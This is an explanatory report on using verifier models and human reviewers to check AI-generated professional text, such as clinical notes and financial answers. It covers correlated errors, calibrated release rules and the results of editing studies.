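Fixed rules can't cover most of what matters in professional text, so an office that wants to check the rest without a person needs a verifier model. Verifier models catch most errors in some kinds of text, but an office can't determine from their scores alone which outputs are safe to release. To determine that, people have to evaluate a sample of the outputs the verifier accepts.

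### Three designs

A scoring judge takes the request, the output and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict or a number. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) compares several ways to get the number. One is to ask the model how likely the answer is to be right, either once or several times with the replies averaged. Another is to ask whether the answer is right and use the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Raw scores tend to be overconfident, so Fanconi and van der Schaar adjusted them using 100 answers they had already graded.

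A scoring judge can assess anything its instructions can describe, including tone and completeness, but it may apply the instructions too loosely or too strictly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as meeting a whole requirement and sometimes added requirements of their own, such as specific wording.

In claim-by-claim comparison, software splits the output into claims, finds a passage for each in the record or guideline, and uses a model to check whether the passage supports the claim. A reviewer can then see which sentence failed. This method misses omissions unless the software also checks that each important fact in the record appears in the output.

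A mixed design checks dates, numbers and identifiers with exact rules, and checks meaning with a learned model. A learned model may treat 4 May and 5 May as nearly the same, while a rule that has found both dates will always tell them apart. But no simple rule can decide whether "tolerated the drug well" agrees with a nurse's note about mild nausea.

Writing the exact rules takes work, and models can do some of it. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had models write small Python checks, test them on graded outputs and revise them. They measured the results by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls if a check accepts wrong outputs or rejects right ones. On a test of calling software functions, the F1 of GPT-5.4's checks rose from 30.1 to 85.1 on outputs from the model used to develop them, but was only 49.7 on outputs from a different model. Other checks carried over to a different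 model's outputs much better, but an office should still retest its checks whenever it changes the model that writes its text.

### Damage reports for medical devices

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a test of a mixed design with a German engineer who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. His reports carry legal weight. Because they also contain confidential data, a small language model drafts them on a local computer.

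Before the model writes a chapter, fixed rules check that the engineer has supplied the required information, such as the type of device. Afterwards, software compares the dates, numbers and identifiers in the draft with those in the engineer's notes, treating 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. For ordinary statements, a learned model represents each sentence as a list of numbers, and the software combines five measures of how similar two sentences are. It looks for statements the notes don't support and for information the draft leaves out.

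The researchers planted false content in some texts and removed information from others, with 100 test runs for each part of the system.

| Part of the text | Method | False content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Exact rules | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | Learned similarity | 72% | 65% |

The exact rules missed 17% of the false values, probably because software has to recognise a date or serial number before comparing it, and the rules don't cover every way of writing one. Statements are harder to check because a false one can differ from the true one by a single word, as in "the pump failed before the fall" and "the pump failed after the fall".

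Sigloch and Benzmüller don't report how often the system flagged correct statements, and an office would need that figure to judge the design. Suppose a report contains 200 statements, 2 of them false, and the system catches 72% of false statements but flags 5% of true ones. It would raise about 11 flags, and only 1 or 2 of them would mark real errors.

The engineer reviews the flags and signs every report, so the study didn't test release without a person. He spent 30% less time on three reports written with the system than on three written without it. Writing took half as long, but the final review took twice as long. These figures are rough because they come from one user and six reports, but some of the work seems to have moved from writing to checking.

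### A model judge at the Mayo Clinic

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compared a scoring judge with physicians. Between March and August 2026, 112 surgical patients at two Mayo Clinic sites had 1,285 exchanges with an assistant that answers questions about their procedures. Two physicians rated each reply independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. They counted a reply as wrong if it was incorrect or incomplete, sent a patient to the emergency services unnecessarily, or dealt with a matter outside the assistant's task.

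The judge received the patient's question, the reply, the type of surgery and approved guidance. Collaco and colleagues instructed it to apply the physicians' own criteria step by step. They had refined these instructions on 132 simulated questions and did not change them for the real ones.

| | Physicians: right | Physicians: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 878 | 35 |
| Judge rejected | 50 | 322 |

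The judge caught 322 of the 357 wrong replies, or 90.2%, and rejected 5.4% of the correct ones. If the clinic had released only the replies the judge accepted, 35 of those 913 replies, or 3.8%, would have been wrong, compared with 27.8% without a check. That is a large improvement, and the judge's catch rate was much higher than that of physicians in most of the experiments on automation bias. But physicians would still have had to handle 372 exchanges, 29% of the total, and the 35 wrong replies would have reached patients.

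Some of the 50 false rejections may not have been mistakes. In half of them, the judge's reason for rejection was that the reply, though relevant, didn't answer the patient's exact question, for example about timing. A hospital could reasonably prefer the stricter standard, though physicians would then have more replies to review.

Judges don't perform this well on every task. Williams and colleagues studied replies to community health workers and found that the best judge matched human evaluators on only 4 of 11 criteria, according to a summary by Collaco and colleagues. The Mayo judge had explicit criteria and approved guidance to compare with, which a judge lacks when an office only asks it whether a letter is good.

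Even high agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge applies the intended criterion. If good discharge letters are usually long, a judge that favours long letters will agree with physicians until a model starts writing long, bad ones. Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, proposes testing for this by splitting the criterion into yes-or-no questions, combining the model's answers by a fixed rule, and comparing the result with the model's overall verdicts. When AMALIA, a Portuguese language model, judged whether texts took a moral stance on authority, it agreed with trained people almost as well as much larger models did, but its answers to the separate questions reproduced only about half of that performance. A larger model showed no such gap. A hospital could run the same test on its judge by asking separately whether a letter names each changed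 dose and whether it gives a reason for the change.

### When both models make the same mistake

The Mayo assistant and its judge both ran on Google's gemini-2.5-flash. If the model gets a piece of guidance wrong when it writes a reply, it may make the same mistake when it checks the reply. The judge could consult extra clinical material, which may have helped, but the study had no second judge for comparison, so it can't show how many of the 35 missed errors were missed because the same model did both jobs.

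Using a different model doesn't remove the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. An office that upgrades both the model that writes and the model that checks may therefore have fewer errors, but the checking model may detect a smaller share of them.

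A simple verifier might answer each question itself and accept the first model's answer if the two match. Suppose each model gets 100 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10 questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 3, which the verifier accepts. If the verifier is instead wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and the two choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the rate in Kim and colleagues' data, the verifier accepts 30 wrong answers.

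| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| First model is wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Both models are wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Both give the same wrong answer, so it is released | 3.3 | 30 |
| Both are right, so the answer is released | 810 | 850 |
| Released-output error rate | 0.4% | 3.4% |

The released answers are wrong about eight times as often when the models share errors, even though each model is as accurate as before. The office's log would look better, because the models agree on 88% of questions instead of 81%. Agreement between models is therefore a poor measure of quality unless somebody has tested how often they share errors.

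Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because this method marks a correct answer wrong when the judge's own answer is wrong.

More judges help less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 identical patterns of error. By a standard formula, n judges with an average correlation c provide about as much information as

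n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. For ten judges this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth about 4.6, and no number of them would be worth more than 4.8.

Other recent results seem to conflict on how often judges share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of judge, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The results may be compatible, because an overlap of 16% could still be higher than chance. If two judges each err independently in 20% of cases, both will err in only 11% of the cases where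 at least one does. Faulty human labels can also make errors look shared, because two judges that correctly reject such a label will seem to make the same mistake.

A model may be particularly bad at checking its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. As verifiers, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models', with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

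Hiding the first answer from the verifier didn't solve this. When the same model answered again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. It worked better to ask the model about a single visible detail that would distinguish the answer from a rival one, without telling it which answer was being tested. To check a discharge letter this way, a verifier would be asked what dose the record gives for the patient's last day, and its answer would be compared with the letter. These were small models working with images, and the Mayo judge did far better with text and approved guidance, so the 71.0% is not a good estimate for current models on office work. Asking narrow questions about the record probably helps more widely, because it gives the verifier less opportunity to repeat a plausible mistake.

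### What automated checking costs

The amount of computation a check takes depends mostly on how much text the verifier reads. Fanconi and van der Schaar estimate the computation a model uses as its size multiplied by the number of tokens it reads plus the number it writes, with written tokens weighted more heavily because they take more computation.

Suppose writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, a patient's record has 10,000 tokens, and the discharge letter has 600. Reading the record and writing the letter then costs 10,000 + 5 × 600 = 13,000 units. The table shows the cost of checking the letter with a model of the same size, assuming the letter contains 20 claims of 30 tokens each and each verdict takes 10 tokens.

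| Check | Units | Compared with writing the letter |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole letter | 10,650 | 0.8 times |
| 20 claims, each compared with the whole record | 201,600 | 15.5 times |
| 20 claims, each compared with a 500-token passage | 11,600 | 0.9 times |

Searching for a short passage makes claim-by-claim comparison affordable, but the search can pick the wrong passage, and the verifier may then reject a true claim or accept an outdated one. The table leaves out the cost of the search and the discounts some suppliers give for reading the same text repeatedly. Checking time can also matter. The exact rules that Sigloch and Benzmüller ran before a draft took under 20 milliseconds, while checking the statements in one chapter took 16.6 seconds on average.

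Computing is usually a small part of the cost of automated verification. Cho and Sun generated and scored 88,720 answers to financial questions for an estimated $317, including preliminary tests, or about a third of a cent per answer. A minute of an expert's time costs far more. The larger costs are for the time experts spend reviewing correct outputs that the verifier sends them unnecessarily, and for the expert evaluations needed to find out whether its scores can be trusted.

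### From a score to a release rule

Many systems escalate by confidence. In the system that Fanconi and van der Schaar tested, a small model answers first. If its score is too low, a larger model answers instead, and if the estimate is too uncertain, the question goes to a person. They choose the limits to minimise

P(wrong answer released) + a × (average computing cost) + b × P(escalated),

where a and b express computing and escalation costs as fractions of the damage from one error. With the earlier values of 20 for a person's check and 1,000 for an error, b is 0.02, which gives the same 98% limit as before if computing is free. A score would have to distinguish 98% from 99% reliably for this to work, and 100 graded answers are far too few to show that it does. The system also learns the right answer only for questions it escalates, so it gets no correction for errors it releases.

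Cho and Sun avoid relying on the meaning of the score. Their method treats it as a number that may or may not separate right answers from wrong ones, and uses expert evaluations to find a cutoff that works. It has these steps:

1. The office sets a limit for the released-output error rate, say 5%, and the risk it will accept of adopting a rule that breaks the limit, say 10%.
2. It lists candidate rules in advance. Each combines a score threshold with a limit on the number of attempts. Three thresholds and one to ten attempts give 30 rules.
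3. It runs the system on pilot tasks, with a threshold chosen at random for each. The first model writes an answer, the verifier model scores it and gives feedback, and the first model revises it until the score reaches the threshold or ten attempts have failed.
4. An expert judges whether the first answer to reach the threshold is right. The pilot stops after a number of evaluations fixed in advance.
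5. A statistical test, corrected for the number of rules, determines which rules have enough evidence that they meet the limit.
6. The office adopts the approved rule that released the largest share of pilot tasks. If the test approves none, experts continue to do all the work.

In daily use, the system releases the first answer that reaches the chosen threshold within the allowed attempts and escalates every other task. The experts evaluate only answers that a rule would have released, so their evaluations are direct evidence of the error rate in that rule's released output. One evaluation can count for several rules. For example, the evaluation of an answer that passed on the third attempt counts for all eight rules that have the same threshold and allow three or more attempts.

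The test in step 5 is a binomial test. Suppose the experts found B errors among R answers that a rule would have released, and let L be the error limit. If the true error rate were exactly L, the probability of finding B errors or fewer would be

Σ (R choose k) × L^k × (1 − L)^(R − k), summed over k from 0 to B.

A small value means that so few errors would be unlikely if the rule's true error rate were exactly at the limit, which is evidence that the true rate is below it.

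If the office tests one rule fixed in advance and the experts find no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − L)^R. With a limit of 5%, 0.95^45 is 0.099, so 45 error-free evaluations support an error rate below 5% at 90% confidence. With a limit of 1%, 0.99^230 is also 0.099, so the office needs 230 error-free evaluations. If the experts find one error, the number of evaluations needed for the 5% limit rises from 45 to 77.

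Even a good rule can fail such a small test. If 1.2% of a rule's released answers are wrong, it has only about a 58% chance of getting through 45 evaluations without an error. If an error appears, the office can't add more evaluations and treat the result as if it had planned them from the start.

Testing 30 rules requires stronger evidence for each than testing one, because there are more chances for a bad rule to pass by luck. If all 30 were bad and each had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 96% of the time. The rules share evaluations, so the chance is lower in practice, but it could still be far above 10%. Cho and Sun therefore divide the 10% risk among the rules before collecting data. They use the Holm procedure, which starts with the rule that has the strongest result relative to its share of the risk. When a rule passes, its share goes to the remaining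 rules, and testing stops at the first failure. Each of the three rules that allow ten attempts receives a ninth of the 10%, or about 1.1%. For such a rule, 88 error-free evaluations are always enough to support the 5% limit, compared with 45 if it were the only rule.

### Automating answers about financial reports

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about company reports. The questions require finding figures in several tables and doing calculations with them. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini wrote the answers and a stronger model, gpt-6-luna, scored them. The share of correct answers rose from 53.60% on the first attempt to 88.65% by the tenth. The feedback helped, but releasing every answer after ten attempts would have meant an error rate of about 11%.

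The researchers set a limit of 5% and repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of expert evaluations. They then applied the chosen rules to 1,000 other questions and compared them with simpler rules that used only scores and released an answer after several high scores in a row.

| Release rule | Share of questions automated | Released-output error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated with 1,000 expert evaluations | 2.50% | 1.20% |
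| Calibrated with 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Calibrated with 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Score of at least 0.90, three times in a row | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Score of at least 0.95, five times in a row | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Score of 1.00, three times in a row | 1.30% | 0% |
| Score of 1.00, five times in a row | 0.10% | 0% |

The score-only rules either exceeded the 5% error limit or automated at most 1.30% of the questions. Even a seemingly strict rule, which required a score of 0.95 repeated five times, would have released answers of which more than 5% were wrong.

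More evaluations raised the figure from 2.50% to 24.17% mainly by making calibrations more likely to approve a rule that had been good all along. The rule releases an answer if it scores a perfect 1.00 within ten attempts, which automates 25% of the questions. With 1,000 evaluations, three of the 30 calibrations approved this rule and the other 27 approved none. With 5,000 evaluations, 29 of the 30 approved it.

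The perfect-score rule released 250 of the 1,000 test questions, so its 1.20% error rate represents only 3 wrong answers, and the 30 calibrations reused the same questions. The 95% confidence interval for 3 errors in 250 runs from about 0.2% to 3.5%. The whole interval is below the 5% limit, so the evidence supports the claim that the rule met its limit, but not that its error rate is close to 1.20%.

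The two lower thresholds released too many errors, yet they accounted for most of the 5,000 evaluations because they let through far more answers and experts had to judge them all. The released shares imply that only about 550 to 650 evaluations were of answers with a perfect score. An office that tested only the strictest threshold could therefore use far fewer evaluations, as long as it chose that threshold before seeing the results.

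Whether calibration saves work depends on volume. Suppose an expert needs 5 minutes to evaluate an answer and 15 to produce one. Evaluating 5,000 answers for calibration then takes about 417 hours. Automating 24.17% of the questions saves an average of 3.6 minutes per question, so the office recovers that time after about 6,900 questions. A bank that answers hundreds of similar questions a day would reach that number within weeks, but a small law firm might never reach it.

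Hard questions are less suitable for automatic release. On 1,676 questions that mostly required three or more calculations, the perfect-score rule had an error rate of 1.48% in the calibration data, but with the 5% limit it passed none of the 30 calibrations, even after 800 evaluations. It passed 22 of the 30 when the limit was 10%, and on average the system automated 10.63% of the questions.

Extra attempts could also make the released answers worse. At a threshold of 0.90, 13.46% of the hard answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.68% of those that passed later. Each revision gives a wrong answer another chance to get a high score. When the threshold was a perfect score, only 2 of the 238 answers that passed later were wrong, so extra attempts can be useful if the threshold is strict enough.

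### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the system that the experts evaluated. If a supplier replaces either model, or the office changes the instructions, the scores may no longer separate right answers from wrong ones as they did in the pilot, so the office has to repeat the calibration. It can reuse the pilot tasks, but experts have to evaluate the new answers.

The mix of tasks must also stay the same. Suppose 90% of released answers concern simple questions and 0.5% of these are wrong, while the other 10% concern hard questions and 7.5% of these are wrong. The overall error rate is 1.2%. If hard questions later make up 70% of released answers, the overall rate rises to 5.4%, although neither model has changed. A bank could see such a shift when new accounting rules come in. Experts who regularly check a random sample of released answers would detect the shift, but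 only after some wrong answers had gone out.

The test treats the experts' judgments as correct, but professionals often miss a model's errors. If experts notice only 60% of wrong answers, a true error rate of 5% looks like 3%. To support a 5% limit at 90% confidence, the office then needs 76 evaluations without a detected error instead of 45. Cho and Sun graded the answers in their case study against the benchmark's solutions and the original financial reports, so the study doesn't show how the method works with hurried judgments in an office.

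With the settings above, there is also up to a 10% chance that calibration leads the office to adopt a rule whose true error rate is at or above the limit. The office can lower this risk only by collecting more evaluations or automating less.

Finally, the guarantee applies to an average error rate that counts every error equally. A system that releases 10,000 answers with an error rate of 1.2% releases about 120 wrong ones. In answers to the Mayo Clinic's patient questions, one error could be a misplaced comma and another could tell a patient to keep taking a blood thinner before surgery. An office can test separately for severe errors, but supporting a rate below 0.1% at 90% confidence takes 2,302 evaluations with no severe errors. Where a single error could do irreversible harm, it is more practical to identify questions by subject and send them to a person regardless of the answer's score.

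## Why store generated text for people to edit?

When a system writes a new answer to every question, experts have something new to check each time, even though much of what an office sends out could be reused. For example, a hospital gives much the same instructions to patients who take a blood thinner and are about to have an operation: when to take the last dose, when to start again, and whom to call about bleeding. The hospital can have a language model write one sheet for each drug and type of operation, rather than new instructions for each patient. A pharmacist can then correct the sheet, and the hospital can save it and give it to every patient it applies to.

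When the pharmacist corrects a saved sheet, every later patient gets the correction. If the model writes a new sheet for each patient, a correction helps only one of them, and the model may repeat the mistake in the next sheet. Saved sheets also give every patient the same text, so a nurse who takes a call about bleeding knows what the caller has read. The software can keep every version with its date and the name of the person who changed it, so the hospital can trace who received a faulty one. The hospital can also compare the model's draft with the corrected sheet to learn what the model gets wrong.

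A mistake that a pharmacist misses in saved text reaches every later patient who receives that text, so the case for saving text depends on how well people edit it.

### One review for many readers

Let N be the number of times people use a text before the hospital replaces it. As before, ρ is the probability that the model's text is right, D the damage each time someone uses a wrong one, η the share of errors a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. A review then prevents an average of (1 − ρ)ηD in damage per use. If the hospital saves the corrected text, it pays for the review once and gets this benefit N times, so the review is worthwhile when

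N(1 − ρ)ηD ≥ c.

Suppose a stored text is 99% likely to be right, a wrong text does damage of 100 per use, a review costs 20, and the reviewer catches half the errors. The review prevents 0.5 in damage per use on average, so it breaks even at 40 uses. If the model wrote a new text for each of the 40 uses, reviewing them all would cost 800 and prevent the same 20 in damage.

Solving the formula for ρ gives the highest value at which a review is worthwhile, 1 − c/(NηD). This limit is 0.60 for one use, 0.96 for 10, 0.99 for 40 and 0.999 for 400. The hospital should therefore review a text that thousands of patients will read even if the model that wrote it is almost always right. It may also want to pay for a second review. At 1,000 uses, the first review prevents 500 in damage, and a second pharmacist who catches half of the errors the first one missed prevents another 250. Each review costs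 20.

N should count only the uses before somebody would have corrected the text anyway. Suppose one in twenty readers of a wrong sheet notices the error and reports it. On average, 20 people then use the sheet before the hospital corrects it, so a review in advance prevents only 10 in damage and isn't worth a cost of 20. For a misprinted room number, the hospital could reasonably publish the sheet and wait for complaints. But patients are unlikely to notice that the sheet stops a drug one day too late, so for that error N is the full number of uses.

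Saving the text also concentrates the risk, as happens when many hospitals rely on one model. If 1,000 patients receive the same saved sheet, there is a 1% chance that they all get a wrong one, or 0.5% after review.

### What editors do to generated reports

People in offices were editing computer-written text long before language models. Computer scientist Ehud Reiter has worked for decades on natural language generation (NLG), which for most of that time meant programs that turned data into reports by fixed rules. In *Humans post-editing NLG-generated narratives*, Reiter (2022) says that some editors of such drafts only fix mistakes, while others rewrite the whole text in their own style. He has seen edits make a text worse for its readers because the editor's style was idiosyncratic and confusing.

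An earlier project suggests how this can happen. In *Choosing words in computer-generated weather forecasts* (2005), Reiter, Sripada and colleagues found that forecasters meant different things by the same words. Some used "by evening" to mean six o'clock, and others used it to mean midnight. The researchers gave their program consistent rules for choosing words, and readers preferred its forecasts to those written by people, partly because of the wording. A forecaster who replaced the program's phrase with his own favourite could have made the forecast less clear while believing he had improved it.

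Reiter advises companies to tell editors exactly what to change, check their work, and give them feedback if they edit too much or too little. He also warns against giving the job to people who fear that the system will replace them. The draft can help editors by including reminders such as INSERT EXPLANATION HERE and marking paragraphs with CHECK THIS. It may need to be shorter than a text nobody edits, because editing a long report takes more time.

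This account is one practitioner's experience, published without counts on the website of a company that sells such software. Mistakes in his rule-based reports were generally rare, and editors mostly added information that the program didn't have. His observations about editors probably apply to language models better than his observations about errors do.

### Edited discharge documents in Kyoto and Seoul

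Editing can improve a model's draft a lot. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen physicians each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients. Eight edited drafts from a system that used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to extract facts from the record and put them into templates. The other nine used the same templates without the model. Ophthalmologists who didn't know how each document was produced rated its overall quality from 0 to 10.

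| | Discharge summary | Referral letter |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Physician without the model | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Draft edited by a physician | 7.8 | 8.0 |

The edited drafts scored highest for both kinds of document. But after adjustment for repeated documents from the same physician, their advantage over physicians working alone was clear only for referral letters, at 1.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.93). The trial has other weaknesses. Only one person rated each case, and the raters belonged to the research team and correctly guessed which group a document came from more often than chance would explain. The department had also helped develop the system.

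The physicians didn't clearly save time by using the model. Those who had it took an estimated 59 seconds less for a summary and 53 seconds more for a referral letter, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Takayama and colleagues suggest that a rigid template suits summaries, which are highly standardised, but that physicians write referral letters in their own ways and had to rework the drafts.

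Emergency physicians in Seoul saved more time and edited less. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six physicians write discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand and, after an hour's break, edit a model's drafts for the same cases. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, though the physicians had already seen every case when they edited the drafts. Three other physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written.

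| | Unedited draft | Edited draft | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Conciseness | 3.98 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Clinical usefulness | 4.16 | 4.17 | 3.85 |

Editing made the notes more concise but slightly lowered the ratings for completeness and correctness. For patients who had also seen a specialist, the raters found the unedited drafts more useful than the edited ones. These losses were small, and those in completeness and correctness were no longer statistically significant when Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case. Still, editing improved quality much less in Seoul than in Kyoto. The most likely reason is that the Seoul drafts were better to begin with, because the researchers had trained the model on 592 selected discharge cases from the same hospital.

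Drafts that score well on average can still contain a dangerous sentence. One of the 50 drafts in Seoul described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this invented procedure, and the least experienced one left it in. That is a catch rate of 83%, but with so few observations the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. The physicians had also written their own note on that patient shortly before, which must have made the error easier to notice.

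Six other drafts left something out. Song and colleagues checked the notes the physicians had written by hand for those cases, and 21 of 36 left out the same item. The researchers take this as a sign that the omissions weren't critical. It also means editors can't be relied on to add what they would have forgotten themselves.

The edited notes stayed close to the model's drafts. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording, they scored 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the notes the same physicians wrote themselves. Only one physician's edited notes were about as close to that physician's own notes as to the drafts. This similarity to the drafts explains why editing was so fast, and it isn't a fault if the draft is right. But whoever or whatever writes the draft largely determines the final note.

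Editing may work best when errors are easy to notice. *For the record*, a review of systems that draft clinical notes from recorded conversations, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which gives an editor a reason to stop, whereas a language model's mistakes usually fit the sentence around them.

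### Messages that went out with the error still in them

Physicians did much worse with draft replies to patients. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 model-written replies in a simulation. Four replies contained serious errors. One misspelt the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth dismissed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

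At least 13 of 20 physicians missed each of the four errors in AI-drafted patient portal messages, and only one corrected all four, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

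For each error, 7 to 9 of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty reply without any edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least 4 must have edited the reply without correcting it. An edit therefore doesn't show that somebody has checked the facts. A hospital that counted every edited message as reviewed would overestimate its safety.

If reviewers of a saved text also catch only a third of the errors, the review in the earlier example becomes worthwhile at 60 uses instead of 40, which is still few for a sheet that every surgical patient receives. A reply to one patient's question is used only once (N = 1), so such a poor review may not be worthwhile unless an error would do a lot of damage.

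In this simulation, 4 of 18 drafts were seriously wrong. Physicians would probably see such errors less often in daily work, and reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. But a physician may know the patient who wrote the message, which could reveal a mistake they would miss in a simulation.

Many professionals admit that they don't check all the text a language model generates for them. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. Fifty-six used a chatbot at least weekly to help with clinical documents, most often referral or discharge letters. On average, these 56 estimated that they checked 70% of outputs line by line before putting them into the record, and 36 of them had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

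Users who trusted the chatbot more tended to check less, though the correlation was weak (−0.31). Those who had encountered a serious error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the rest. The survey can't show which caused which, since people who check more also find more errors. It also doesn't show that errors from the other 30% of outputs reached the record, because some users may have skimmed those texts or checked only the risky parts. Users estimated their own checking rates and may have overstated them.

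Even a safe draft can take more time to edit than it saves. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much physicians would have to change by comparing drafts from three small language models with 300 replies by clinicians paid to write good answers without the usual time pressure. The drafts contained 26% of what the clinicians had written, and only 7% of each draft matched anything in the clinician's reply, so a physician who wanted to send exactly that reply would have to delete most of the draft and write most of the reply.

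These figures overstate the editing needed, because two good replies to the same patient can differ. When Seegmiller and colleagues compared only broad themes, such as medication or follow-up, the drafts covered 74% of the clinician's reply. The drafts were particularly bad at asking patients for missing information. Training the models on 144,000 earlier conversations raised the share of draft text that matched the clinician's reply to 15%, but the drafts then covered only 16% of the clinician's content.

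Other evidence on message drafts is similarly mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of model-written replies. Readers often rated the drafts as comparable to clinicians' replies or better, but in real clinics few clinicians used them, nearly all drafts needed edits, and measured time savings were inconsistent. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians judged that drafts from two systems run by the hospital itself needed less editing than those built into Epic, a widely used records system. The difference was largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness. The study covered only 51 messages.

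### Learning from the edits

A hospital that saves both the model's draft and the final version soon has a large collection of the model's mistakes. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes a system for classifying errors, built and tested using 146,681 messages from three months at Stanford Health Care. Each message came with the model's draft and the reply the clinician sent. Paying experts to grade drafts would take years to produce that many examples.

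The edits are harder to interpret than expert grades. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found many corrections to names, doses and details of tests, which often point to real errors. But clinicians also turned paragraphs into lists and moved information under other headings. The 30 clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* edited drafts to make them accurate, reduce their own legal risk and meet billing requirements. If a hospital counted every edit as an error, it could spend months improving a model that was already right.

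Asking the editor for a reason helps with this. When the pharmacist changes a sheet, the software could ask her to choose "wrong", "missing", "unclear" or "style", which takes a second or two. The hospital should still have someone recheck a sample of unedited texts, because the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study left most of the serious errors unedited. A developer who trains a model on the edits alone will teach it to avoid the mistakes that editors notice and to copy their habits, including the confusing ones that Reiter describes.

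### Expert-corrected answers about cataract surgery

CataractBot, a chatbot at an eye hospital in Bangalore, combines immediate answers with saved corrections. Patients and the relatives caring for them ask about cataract surgery on WhatsApp, and a language model answers from texts the hospital has approved. Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (*CataractBot*, 2024) first tried it with 55 people, who said they trusted it because experts verified the answers.

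In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) followed 318 users of a chatbot for 24 weeks. The chatbot marks each new answer as unverified and sends it to the patient's doctor or, for questions about appointments and insurance, to a coordinator. The expert confirms the answer or types a correction, which the model uses to write a new reply. A senior surgeon then decides which of these questions and answers to add to the collection that the chatbot draws on for later answers.

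Experts marked 65.6% of the answers as accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. The chatbot also replied "I don't know" less often. Both changes are what lasting corrections should produce, but there was no comparison group. Experts may also have become less strict, or patients may have started asking easier questions. Some of the answers the experts approved were probably wrong, since they judged short answers on their phones between other tasks.

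Turning a reply into reusable text took extra work. The surgeon reviewed 290 answers and accepted 205, about half of them after editing. Most edits added information, and others replaced specific dates or staff names with wording that applied to every patient. The effort c for a saved text therefore includes making it reusable as well as correcting the answer for the first person who asked.

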